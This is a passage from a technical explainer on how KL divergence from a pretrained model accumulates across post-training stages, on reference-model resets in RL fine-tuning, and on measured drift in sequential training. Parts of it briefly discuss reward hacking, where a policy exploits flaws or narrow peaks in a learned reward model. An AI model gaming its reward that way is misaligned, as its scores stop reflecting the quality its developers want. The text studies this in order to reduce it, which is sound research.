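half the squared distance between the means in units of $\sigma$. A step of $\varepsilon$ nats then has length $\sigma\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. After $T$ such steps in the same direction, the distance is $T$ times as long and the KL is $T^2\varepsilon$. If every step is at right angles to all the others, Pythagoras gives $T\varepsilon$. If each step reverses the one before, the total after an even number of steps is zero. Ten steps of 0.1 nats can therefore end 10 nats from the start, or 1 nat, or none.

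The three cases match the sign of the extra term in the identity. A linear reward moves a Gaussian's mean in the direction that increases the reward, and the second step raises the first reward only if it moves the mean partly in the first reward's direction.

Small training steps behave in much the same way. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) writes the KL of one policy update as

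$$\tfrac12(\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k)^{\top}F(\xi)(\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k),$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to the parameters, and $\xi$ is a point between the old and new parameters. This is again half a squared length. If $F$ stays about the same throughout a run, random gradient noise mostly produces steps at right angles, which contribute $T\varepsilon$, and any consistent trend contributes in proportion to $T^2$.

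Even a weak trend shared by all the steps eventually accounts for most of the total KL. Suppose that a tenth of each step's length lies in one common direction, and the rest is at right angles to that direction and to the rest of every other step. The common part then accounts for about half of the total KL after 100 steps and 91% after 1,000. R1-Zero had 26 reference periods. If each had moved the model by the same number of nats $\varepsilon$, the total could have been anywhere from zero to $676\varepsilon$ under this approximation, and the penalty would have been the same in each case.

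The approximation breaks down when $F$ changes a lot along the way, as it does in the two-outcome example. For a feature with probability $p$, the Fisher information with respect to its log-odds is $p(1-p)$. This is almost zero while the feature is extremely rare, so stage one could move the log-odds by 993 with a KL of less than 1 nat. Stage two moved them by only 6.9, but its KL was nearly three times as large.

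Gaussians with unequal variances fall between these cases. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, worked out the largest possible total for two steps of given size, in any number of dimensions. For small steps of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ nats it is approximately

$$\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+2\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2},$$

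the same as for two aligned shifts of the mean. An earlier bound, in *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2021), was about twice as large for equal steps. Researchers had used it to extend a safety guarantee in reinforcement learning from one update to several.

The total can exceed the sum of the steps by a larger factor when the steps are larger. Two steps of 0.1 nats can give 0.50 nats, and two steps of 1 nat can give 8.14. Xiao and colleagues show that the worst case leaves the mean alone and widens the distribution in the same direction at each step, multiplying the variance by about 4.5 when each step is 1 nat. The final model then often produces outputs that the first model would very rarely produce. Post-training usually makes a model's responses less varied, which is closer to the opposite case, where two steps of 1 nat each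 narrow the distribution in the same direction and the total is 2.45 nats. A pipeline that only concentrates probability on responses the pretrained model already produced fairly often is therefore less exposed to this growth than one that teaches the model something new, although text is not Gaussian and these figures do not carry over to it.

TRPO's hard limit has the same weakness, because it applies only between each policy and the one before it. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, designed it to make each update improve the reward, and that goal doesn't depend on the distance from the first policy. With a limit of 0.01 nats per step, a hundred Gaussian steps in the same direction could end 100 nats from the first policy. Schulman and colleagues also found it impractical to enforce the limit in every situation, so the working algorithm limits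 the average KL instead.

### Bounds from the largest log-ratio

An average can hide a large change to a rare response, but a maximum can't. Let $m_t$ be the largest value of $\log(\pi_t/\pi_{t-1})$ over all responses. Log-ratios add from stage to stage, so the largest log-ratio between $\pi_T$ and $\pi_0$ is at most $\sum_t m_t$. The KL is an average of that log-ratio and cannot be larger than its maximum, so

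$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\|\pi_0)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t.$$

For exact optima, the reward range and the coefficient determine the maximum. If stage $t$'s rewards lie between 0 and $R_t$, then $\log Z_t$ is never negative, and no response can gain more than $R_t/\beta_t$ nats. The total is therefore at most

$$S=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{R_t}{\beta_t},$$

whether the stages share a reward or not. In the three-answer example, $S$ is 8 nats, and the actual distance is 3.67.

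We can do somewhat better, because a log-ratio cannot be at its maximum for every response. *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling* (2026) bounds the divergence using only the width of the range in which the log-ratio falls. Applied to KL, its result becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\|\pi_0)\le u-1-\log u,\qquad u=\frac{S}{1-e^{-S}}.$$

This brings the 8 nats down to 4.92. The improvement is large when $S$ is small, because the bound then shrinks roughly as $S^2/8$. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) has a simpler bound of the same kind, half the square of the largest change in any option's score after subtracting the average change. With the coefficients used for language models, $S$ is seldom that small. Three rounds with rewards up to 1 and $\beta=0.1$ give $S=30$, and the sharper formula lowers the bound only from 30 nats to 25.6.

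If every round uses the same reward, the total distance has another limit, which does not depend on the number of rounds. The chain of optima approaches but never passes the pretrained model conditioned on giving one of the best responses. The distance is therefore at most $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the pretrained model's probability of giving one of those responses. In the three-answer example, this limit is 4.61 nats. It is also 4.61 nats for a math problem that the pretrained model solves 1% of the time, if a program checks the answer. If a model has moved much further than this on such a problem, the extra movement was not needed to maximize the reward and may come from the optimizer, other prompts, or other rewards.

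These limits are useful for exact optima, but they don't cover a run that stops early. Such a run may still satisfy the one-stage limit of $R/\beta$ nats on average while making some outcome that the reward ignores vastly more likely, though still rare. The next stage can then make that outcome common.

The limits can also be too large to be useful. R1-Zero's limit is 1,000 nats in each of its 26 reference periods, so $S$ is 26,000 nats even before GRPO rescales the rewards. That would allow every token in a 10,000-token answer to become 13 times as likely as under the pretrained model.

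### Total variation

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of responses. It ranges from 0 to 1, and it does obey the triangle inequality. Pinsker's inequality connects it to KL:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi')\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi')}.$$

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) uses an equivalent form to turn a KL limit on each policy update into a limit on how much the action probabilities change. If stage $t$ has a KL of at most $\varepsilon_t$, the whole pipeline satisfies

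$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_T,\pi_0)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\varepsilon_t/2}.$$

This bound is the most widely applicable because it requires no assumption about optima or rewards. Ten stages of 0.01 nats each can change the probability of any behavior by at most 71 percentage points. The bound reaches 100 percentage points, where it is uninformative, with ten stages of 0.02 nats each or a single stage of 2 nats.

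Two nats is very little for a long response, since a thousand-token response reaches it at an average of 0.002 nats per token. Working token by token does not avoid the problem, because small differences accumulate over tokens as they do over stages. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) uses the average total variation per action to bound how much a policy change shifts the situations the policy later encounters. For a language model, the situations are partial responses and the actions are tokens. With a discount factor of 0.999, which corresponds to a horizon of about a thousand tokens, the bound becomes vacuous once next-token probabilities differ by an average of about 0.001 in total variation.

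Total variation is also the wrong measure for rare behavior. In the two-outcome example, the stages have total variations of 0.001 and 0.499, which add up to exactly 0.5. Stage one contributes almost nothing to that sum, but it took a feature no one would ever have seen and made it appear once in every thousand responses. If the feature were a harmful action, a developer might care most about that stage.

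### Rényi divergences

The Rényi divergences lie between KL and the maximum log-ratio. For an order $\alpha>1$,

$$D_\alpha(P\|Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\left(\frac{P}{Q}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right].$$

A higher order of Rényi divergence gives more weight to responses with large probability ratios. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) explains that order 1 is the KL divergence itself. Infinite order gives the maximum log-ratio. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) states that the divergence never decreases as the order rises from 1 to infinity. Stage one of the two-outcome example has a KL of 0.99 nats but an order-2 Rényi divergence of 986 nats, so a limit on the order-2 divergence would have caught the problem.

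Much of what we know about chains of these divergences comes from differential privacy, where researchers study how much an algorithm's output distribution can change when one person's record changes. Changing several records creates a chain of such steps, so they need bounds on the divergence between the first and last distributions.

*Rényi Differential Privacy* (2017) proves a weak triangle inequality. For any $a,b>1$ with $1/a+1/b=1$,

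$$D_\alpha(\pi_2\|\pi_0)\le\frac{\alpha-1/a}{\alpha-1}\,D_{a\alpha}(\pi_2\|\pi_1)+D_{b(\alpha-1/a)}(\pi_1\|\pi_0).$$

With $\alpha=a=b=2$, the inequality becomes $D_2(\pi_2\|\pi_0)\le 1.5\,D_4(\pi_2\|\pi_1)+D_3(\pi_1\|\pi_0)$. Since KL is never more than $D_2$, this also bounds the total KL. But the stages need limits at higher orders than the bound on the total, and longer chains need higher orders still. If each of eight steps has a divergence of at most $\varepsilon$ at order 16 in both directions, the total divergence at order 2 is at most $27\varepsilon$.

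A special case of the inequality lets the last stage keep the same order:

$$D_\alpha(\pi_2\|\pi_0)\le D_\alpha(\pi_2\|\pi_1)+D_\infty(\pi_1\|\pi_0).$$

This also holds for KL, as splitting the log-ratio shows. So a limit on the average is enough for the final stage, provided every earlier stage has a limit on its maximum. In practice, developers rarely know which stage will be last, since next year's model may start from this year's.

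A stronger assumption gives a cleaner rule. Suppose each stage satisfies $D_\alpha\le\alpha\rho$ at every order above 1, in both directions. Fitzsimons (2026), in *Better Privacy Guarantees for Larger Groups*, restates a theorem of Bun and Steinke (2016) by which a chain of $T$ such steps satisfies

$$D_\alpha\le\alpha T^2\rho,$$

so the total KL is at most $T^2\rho$. Equal-variance Gaussians with aligned steps meet this bound exactly, so no smaller factor than $T^2$ would be correct in general. Quadratic growth is then the worst case for any distributions whose rare log-ratios are this well controlled, Gaussian or not.

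Dwork and Rothblum (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, have a similar result for KL directly. They assume that the log-ratios at each step have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, with a spread parameter $\tau$. The total KL after two steps is then roughly the sum of the two KLs plus $\tau_1\tau_2$ and some smaller terms. If two steps of 0.01 nats each have the same spread as Gaussian steps, the total is at most 0.048 nats, close to the 0.04 nats for two aligned Gaussian steps.

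### Which assumptions real training meets

The table shows what each assumption implies about the total distance. Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the KL of stage $t$, and the last column refers to published language-model pipelines.

| Assumption about each stage | Bound on the total | Numerical example | Does real training meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on KL and nothing else | None | Stages of 0.99 and 2.76 nats, total of 499 | In some stages; SFT normally has no limit |
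| Equal-variance Gaussians | $(\sum\sqrt{\varepsilon_t})^2$ nats | Ten stages of 0.1 nats: 10 nats | Roughly, while steps are very small |
| A maximum log-ratio $m_t$ | $\sum m_t$ nats | Ten stages with a maximum of 0.5: 5 nats | The maximum is finite, but sampling cannot establish it |
| Exact optimum, reward between 0 and $R_t$ | $\sum R_t/\beta_t$ nats | Three-answer example: 8 nats, actual 3.67 | Rewards from programs are bounded; runs seldom converge |
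| Exact optimum, same reward throughout | $\log(1/p)$ nats | Three-answer example: 4.61 nats, actual 3.67 | As above, and only for a single unchanging reward |
| A limit on KL, with the total measured as total variation | $\sum\sqrt{\varepsilon_t/2}$ | Ten stages of 0.01 nats: 0.71 | Yes where there is a limit, but the bound usually exceeds 1 |
| Rényi divergence at most $\alpha\rho$ at every order, both ways | $T^2\rho$ nats | Ten stages with $\rho=0.01$: 1 nat | Unknown |

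A language model gives every token some positive probability, so its log-ratios are always finite, but this guarantees little else about their size. To establish a maximum log-ratio or a high-order Rényi divergence, a developer would have to know about responses that almost never appear in samples. Clipping doesn't bound either quantity, because it acts only on sampled tokens.

Most of the bounds fail if the pipeline includes even one SFT stage, because SFT has no reward or KL coefficient from which to compute $R_t/\beta_t$, and its examples may have been extremely unlikely under the model before it trained on them.

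Even when a stage has a KL limit, the KL is normally averaged over the training prompts. If it is 500 nats on one prompt in a thousand and zero on the rest, the logged value is 0.5 nats. The next stage may use different prompts, so its average would not include the prompt on which the model changed.

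## Why do developers reset the reference, and what does it gain?

Developers reset the reference because a fixed one can stop a long run from improving, while a run with no KL penalty can become unstable. After a reset, the penalty still slows the model's movement but no longer keeps it near its starting point. Resetting worked better than the alternatives in some experimental settings but not in others, and many of the experiments also changed other parts of the training.

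### How a fixed reference limits a run

*Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) shows that when a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the exact optimum of one KL-regularized stage adds $1/\beta$ to the log-odds of success, and every reset allows the same gain again. For a model that solves a problem 1% of the time, with $\beta=0.2$, the optimum under a fixed reference is a 60% success rate. Once the model reaches that rate, more training against the same reference gains nothing, but resetting the reference to the current model raises the optimum to 99.6%.

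A developer could get the same 99.6% without a reset by using $\beta=0.1$ from the start, so the ceiling alone doesn't justify resets. The case for them depends on whether a strong penalty toward a moving reference trains the model better than a weak penalty toward a fixed one.

### ProRL and its follow-up

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is a training method from NVIDIA. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, ProRL's developers found that ordinary RLVR stalls after a few hundred steps because the KL from the fixed reference grows until it dominates the objective and suppresses the useful gradient.

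*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, describes a long run in detail. The team started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained it on about 136,000 problems in math, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, which took around 16,000 GPU-hours. They tracked validation scores, KL divergence, entropy and response length, and reset the reference mainly when validation scores fell sharply or stopped rising, rather than on a fixed schedule.

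Each "hard reset" replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the model and cleared the optimizer's state. The optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients, and those gradients include the pull toward the old reference.

The most direct evidence comes from the first two of the eight runs. As run 1 continued without a reset, its score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped suddenly. Run 2 began with a hard reset, kept the same settings, and improved. But the hard reset both replaced the reference and cleared the optimizer, so this comparison can't show which change made the difference.

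In later runs, the team also added instruction-following data, penalized responses that never ended, doubled the number of responses per problem for a while, and finally doubled the context window. The team reports average gains of 14.7% on math, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles over the whole recipe. Some of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the original model often put its answers in the wrong kind of tag. These figures show that a small model can keep improving through a long run with resets, but they don't measure how much the resets contributed.

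The explanation that the KL term takes over is also questionable, because the coefficient was only 0.0001. Under GRPO's usual formula, a token's penalty becomes as large as a typical advantage, around 1, only when the reference model gives the token about 10,000 times the probability that the current model does. The penalty could therefore overwhelm the reward mainly through rare tokens with extreme ratios. DeepSeek corrected the formula for V3.2 because of such tokens, so the corrected formula might remove some of the need for resets.

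Developers could also remove the ceiling by dropping the penalty altogether. Liu, Diao and colleagues kept the penalty because it helped prevent entropy collapse, in which a model settles early on a narrow set of outputs and stops exploring. They suggest that the arguments for dropping it apply mostly to pretrained models with no fine-tuning, whereas their model could already reason coherently. In their tests, however, a looser upper clipping limit and an adaptive bonus for varied output also slowed the collapse.

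*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an example where the penalty mattered even though the models were trained from scratch. GRPO's penalty measured KL from the snapshot that had generated the current data. Without it, GRPO collapsed when rewards were sparse and came only at the end, and its error rose during training. The penalty kept the model close to the snapshot while it reused the data behind its advantage estimates for several updates. A moving reference can serve this purpose at least as well as a fixed one.

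### How training can lose the best responses

Huang, Jiang and colleagues, in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, offer a theoretical reason for resets. They measure a model by its response coverage,

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of responses with the highest reward for prompt $x$. For one prompt, this is the average number of attempts the model needs to produce one of those responses, so a lower value is better. If a model succeeds half the time on half the prompts and 1% of the time on the rest, its coverage is 51.

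Reinforcement learning samples from the model being trained, so the model can only learn from good responses that it still produces. Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE, the basic algorithm that PPO and GRPO build on, can make the best response less likely as training proceeds.

The average reward can rise while the probability of the best answer falls. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.17, and the second-best has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.5. The remaining 0.33 is spread over thousands of wrong answers with a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0.62. If the model is a table with one adjustable score per answer, an exact REINFORCE step changes each score in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage. This product is 0.14 for the second-best answer and 0.065 for the best. After renormalization, the average reward is higher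 and the second-best answer is more likely, but the best answer is slightly less likely.

Huang and colleagues construct a case where the loss is far larger. The pretrained model gives an optimal response at least one time in six. Someone who just sampled from it would see one within about six attempts on average. Yet on the way to a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the highest reward, REINFORCE passes through a model whose coverage has grown to

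$$\exp\bigl(\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})\bigr),$$

where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. If the developer wants to come four times as close to the highest reward, the exponent roughly doubles. The number of steps grows at least in proportion to this coverage, because a response that has almost vanished contributes almost no gradient. Reward rises throughout, but it stays on a long plateau until the best response recovers. Sampling noise and interference between prompts play no part in this result, because the proof uses exact gradients and a single prompt.

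The theorem holds for any strength of KL penalty toward the pretrained model, including none. For training to finish within $\varepsilon$ of the highest reward, the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ can't be much larger than $\varepsilon$, or the optimum will stay too close to the pretrained model. With $\beta=0.01$, the penalty acts like a bonus of only 0.1 in reward for a response that has become 22,000 times less likely, so it has little effect until the response has almost disappeared.

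### Why a moving reference avoids the loss

With resets, the developer can use a strong penalty without lowering the final reward. The theory typically sets $\beta$ about as high as the range of the rewards, so each round's target is close to its reference. The target multiplies the probability of the best responses by the largest factor, so their probability never falls between rounds if each round reaches its target exactly. The strong penalty also keeps the model from moving far from the target during a round, when a weakly penalized run can lose the best response.

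For the constructed case, Huang and colleagues show that the number of steps needed grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$ for a version of PPO with resets, but exponentially for REINFORCE with a fixed reference. They also expect online DPO to be vulnerable if it keeps the pretrained model as its reference, because its squared-loss version has the same optimum as KL-regularized reinforcement learning.

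Real rounds only approximate their targets, so the main theorem allows for some error. If there are $T$ rounds and each ends close enough to its exact optimum, the final shortfall in reward is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{T}\log(2\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}}),$$

and on most prompts every model along the way still produces an optimal response at least half as often as the pretrained model did.

"Close enough" is a strict condition, however. Each round must end within

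$$\frac{1}{64\,\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}}\,T^2\log(eT)}$$

nats of its target. For ten rounds and a coverage of 6, this is about 0.000008 nats. The tolerance shrinks faster than $1/T^2$ because the next round builds on the previous round's error.

The full guarantees on samples and gradient steps also apply only to softmax linear policies, in which training adjusts the weights on fixed features. A response in this setup is a single choice instead of a sequence of tokens. Huang and colleagues present the setup as a simplification but expect the main ideas to apply more widely.

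A more basic difference from the theory is that published recipes use much weaker penalties. DeepSeek used $\beta=0.001$ for R1-Zero, and the NVIDIA team used 0.0001. With rewards up to 1, a coefficient equal to the reward range would be 1,000 times DeepSeek's value and 10,000 times NVIDIA's. Huang and colleagues also note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps in the inner loop that is supposed to solve each round. Their theory explains why strong regularization with resets should work, but most of the benefit comes from a setting that these recipes don't use.

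### Access to good responses is not closeness to the pretrained model

A model can have perfect coverage and still be far from the pretrained model, so preserving coverage doesn't necessarily preserve the pretrained model. Suppose the pretrained model answers a question well 10% of the time, with that 10% split equally among a thousand good answers. After training, the model always gives the same one of them. Its coverage has improved from 10 to 1, the best possible value, but it has lost the other 999 good answers and moved 9.2 nats from the pretrained model. The pretrained model conditioned on giving any good answer would be only 2.3 nats away.

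Under the theorem, with rewards between 0 and 1, $\beta=1$ and a coverage of 6, training takes 249 rounds to finish within 0.01 of the highest reward. By the composition rule, these rounds add up to a single stage with a coefficient of 0.004, which is as weak a penalty as a fixed reference would need to get that close. Resets keep training from losing the best responses along the way, but the final model is no closer to the pretrained model than it would be with a fixed reference.

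The definition also counts whichever response scores highest as "optimal", even if it earns that score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model. In that case, the theorem guarantees access to the flawed response. The theory therefore supports resets most clearly when a reliable program checks the answers. For a learned reward, we need evidence of how resets affect the actual quality of responses, not just their scores.

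### Resets with a learned reward model

Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a large "gold" reward model instead of human judges. They labeled pairs of responses with the gold model and trained a smaller reward model on those labels. They then trained the language model with GRPO on the smaller model's scores and evaluated the results with the gold model. This let them measure, separately and exactly, the reward used in training and the quality it is supposed to represent.

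They tuned $\beta$ separately for each method. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets, usually every 200 steps. Between resets, the penalty was therefore about five times as strong as with a fixed reference.

They also tested on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference responses.

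| Task and model | After SFT | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 20.6% | 27.6% | 27.1% |
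| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 3B | 26.3% | 52.8% | 49.2% |

On summaries, resets added 8 to 16 points for three of the models and nothing for the fourth, which already scored highest with a fixed reference. On AlpacaFarm, the differences were small for the two smaller models, and the fixed reference scored 3.6 points higher at 3B.

Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole AlpacaFarm pipeline for the 1.5B model three times, training a new SFT model and reward model each time. The fixed reference did better in two runs (25.1% vs. 22.3% and 27.6% vs. 27.1%), and resets did better in the other (42.4% vs. 38.5%), which had the most accurate reward model. Three runs are few, but the pattern makes sense because resets let a model follow the trained reward further, which helps if the reward is accurate and hurts if it isn't.

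Two other differences may have favored resets on the summarization task. Its reward models were trained on about 278,000 comparisons, while the one for the 3B model on AlpacaFarm was trained on only 43,000. The 3B run also lasted at most 500 steps, long enough for only two resets at the usual interval.

### Why a smaller β did not match resets

If training reached its optimum in every period between resets, resets would give the same model as a smaller $\beta$ with a fixed reference. Ackermann and colleagues compared a fixed reference at $\beta=0.06$ with resets at $\beta=0.3$, using Pythia 1B on the summaries. By step 1,200, the two had about the same trained reward, as the theory predicts, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. No $\beta$ they tried with a fixed reference matched the resets.

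They then kept the original reference but divided $\beta$ by two in the second period, by three in the third, and so on. This schedule has the same ideal optimum as resetting the reference every period. It did better than a constant $\beta$ but not as well as resetting. So weakening the penalty over time accounts for some of the gain, and the new reference seems to contribute something more.

In their explanation, the gradient becomes large at the start of each period, and the trained reward climbs quickly. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks. As it does, the reward becomes less sensitive to small changes in the model's parameters, and the reward model makes fewer errors on the model's current responses. The next period then starts in a region where the reward model is more accurate, and the new reference keeps training near that region. Weakening the penalty toward the original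 model without resetting the reference does not have this effect.

They connect the last two observations with the idea that reward hacking often exploits narrow peaks, where a slight change to a response greatly changes its score. A good response should keep most of its score if its wording changes a little. Their proof of this connection assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, so it applies to text only by analogy, and the evidence for text has to come from the experiments. They also warn that a reward model could give wrong scores across a broad region of responses, which this effect would not avoid.

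Another test supports their account. In runs of 1,500 training steps, resetting less often generally gave better results. If the benefit came simply from removing the old penalty, frequent resets should have done at least as well. The model seems to need time to settle before each reset, so the method takes a lot of computation.

If resets help because the model settles in a flat region, a developer may be able to get the same benefit without moving the reference. Ackermann and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a direct penalty on the size of the gradient. Their method reached 59.2% on AlpacaFarm with a 3B model, ahead of both the fixed reference and resets. However, it doesn't hold the model near any reference.

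Their account and the coverage theory explain different benefits. Coverage collapse slows progress on the trained reward, but in the Pythia comparison the trained rewards were similar and only the gold rewards differed.

### TR-DPO and other moving references

TR-DPO, the version of DPO with a moving reference, has a more mixed record. Gorbatovski and colleagues reported gains over ordinary DPO, but when Ackermann and colleagues ran it on the Reddit summaries, the differences were small. Its win rate was lower than DPO's on Pythia 1B (45.5% vs. 45.9%) and Pythia 2.8B (66.6% vs. 68.0%), but higher on the two Qwen models (49.7% vs. 48.5% and 73.4% vs. 71.6%).

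Ackermann and colleagues suggest that TR-DPO benefits less because DPO has no separate reward model with narrow peaks to avoid. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the reference for a different reason, to stop DPO from making both preferred and rejected responses less likely. GRPO doesn't have that problem, so a result for one method is weak evidence about the other.

For verifiable rewards, the three-round math experiment by Xiong and colleagues suggests that resets help. The model trained with resets scored four points higher on GSM8K than the one trained with a fixed reference at the same $\beta$. *ARMOR* (2026), which stabilizes reinforcement learning with off-policy samples from a reference policy, or anchor, also reached a higher peak when the anchor was updated after 80, 120 or 160 steps than when it was never updated. But an anchor that supplies samples may not act the same way as one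 in a KL penalty.

### What a reset can make worse

The timing of a reset matters because the penalty then makes any faults the current model already has harder to correct. The NVIDIA team often reset after validation scores had fallen, when the latest model may be a poor reference. *ARMOR* compared two starting anchors, one from a run's best checkpoint and another from 60 steps later, when performance had dropped. Performance improved from both, but peaked markedly higher from the best checkpoint. A developer who resets after a decline may do better with a snapshot from before it.

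Resets also make a run harder to control, because the total regularization depends on the number of resets and how far the model moves between them. In the NVIDIA recipe, the total depended on when people decided to intervene, so nobody could have calculated it in advance.

A developer who resets to escape the penalty lets the model move further from its starting point to gain more reward. A developer who needs the finished model to stay near that point can keep the reference fixed and accept less reward. In the example with $\beta=0.2$, the success rate on that problem would then be about 60%, but a single reset could raise it to 99.6%.

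## How far have models been measured to move?

Researchers have measured how far models move during single stages and short sequences of stages. No published study appears to measure KL from a pretrained model to the end of a full production pipeline. Most studies start from an already post-trained model, and several measure something other than KL. One study tracked KL from its starting model across four stages, and the total was sometimes higher than the sum of the KLs for the individual stages and sometimes far lower.

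### What a measurement has to specify

A KL figure is hard to interpret without the starting model, the prompts, the source of the sampled outputs, the estimator and the unit.

In many papers, "base" means an instruction-tuned model, so the reported figures leave out the earlier movement away from the pretrained model. The measured distance also depends on the prompts, because a model's outputs can change very little on some and a lot on others. If the prompts use a chat format that the pretrained model never saw, part of the KL divergence comes from learning that format.

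The direction of the KL divergence depends on which model generated the outputs. If the outputs are fixed text from a third source, the average log-ratio is not a KL divergence and can be negative.

The simplest estimator averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over sampled tokens, but it is noisy and easily misses rare responses. Comparing the probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position reduces the noise, though the result still depends on which partial responses the researcher sampled.

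An average of 0.08 nats per token over 500 tokens comes to 40 nats per response, but this conversion is rough because responses differ in length and tokens differ in how much they change. If half the responses have 100 tokens and average 0.14 nats per token, and the other half have 900 tokens and average 0.02, the means are still 0.08 nats per token and 500 tokens, but the average KL per response is 16 nats. Swapping the two rates raises it to 64 nats.

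### KL over four tasks in sequence

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks, one after another. The tasks were Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target), math problems, chemistry questions, and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages). After each stage, they measured KL from both the previous checkpoint and the original model, using test questions from all four tasks. The original model, which they call the base, had already been post-trained.

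One study compared GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that needs no gradients. This method makes 30 variants of the model by adding random noise to all its parameters, scores each variant, and moves the parameters toward the variants that scored well. Neither method used a KL penalty.

Under evolution strategies, the KL from the original model, measured on Countdown, was 0.206 nats after the Countdown stage. It rose to 0.436, 0.536 and 0.551 as the model trained on the other three tasks, so more than half of the final KL came from training on other tasks. Under GRPO, the KL was 0.376 nats after the Countdown stage and 0.435 at the end.

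The published values for each stage also let us compare the sum of the steps with the total distance. The table gives averages over three runs, in nats.

| Test questions | Evolution strategies: sum of stages | Evolution strategies: total from start | GRPO: sum of stages | GRPO: total from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.417 | 0.435 |
| Math | 0.224 | 0.288 | 0.077 | 0.091 |
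| Chemistry | 2.456 | 2.013 | 1.420 | 1.282 |
| BoolQ | 0.523 | 0.545 | 1.774 | 0.194 |

The total exceeds the sum in five of the eight cases, by at most about 30%. This is far below the extreme growth that is possible in theory. But these runs have only four stages with different aims, so they provide little evidence about a long run on one reward.

GRPO's result on BoolQ shows a later stage undoing an earlier change. After the chemistry stage, the average KL on BoolQ was 1.904 nats, with a standard deviation of 3.140. With three runs, those figures imply that one was about 5.5 nats from the original model and the others about 0.1. The next stage trained on BoolQ itself and brought the average down to 0.194. No run moved more than 0.322 nats in that stage, so the KL for the move back was much smaller than for the move away. This can happen because KL depends on direction, and a model that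 now answers in a very unusual way may still give some probability to the usual one.

Training on one task can also change the model substantially on others. When the model was trained on math with evolution strategies, the KL for that stage was 0.078 nats on math questions and 0.620 on chemistry questions. On average, drift on the other tasks was 53% of the drift on the trained task under evolution strategies and 23% under GRPO, with wide variation between runs.

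Hoy and colleagues repeated the experiment once with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On Countdown, the KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.069 to 0.170 nats under evolution strategies and from 0.072 to 0.099 under GRPO. On chemistry, GRPO ended further from the starting model, at 2.330 nats compared with 1.362 for evolution strategies. Almost all of GRPO's change on chemistry came during the chemistry stage, when the KL rose from 0.107 to 2.306.

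The tables do not specify whether these are nats per token or per response, but they are probably averages per token. Sorting responses into right and wrong cannot raise the KL between two models, so a change in accuracy sets a minimum for the KL per response. Under GRPO, Qwen's accuracy on Countdown rose from 17.2% to 69.2%, which requires at least 0.66 nats per response, more than the reported 0.376. This is not certain, because Hoy and colleagues measured accuracy by always taking the model's most likely next token, and sampled responses might score differently. If the figures are per token, GRPO's final 0.435 nats on Countdown would be about 87 nats for a 200-token answer.

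Distance between parameters was a poor substitute for KL. By the end, evolution strategies had moved Qwen's parameters 94 times as far as GRPO had, but the KL on Countdown was only 27% larger. Most of that movement was a random walk in directions that barely affected the training tasks. The distance from the original parameters roughly doubled, from 87 after one task to 173 after four, as it would if every step were at right angles to the others.

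### Which tokens change

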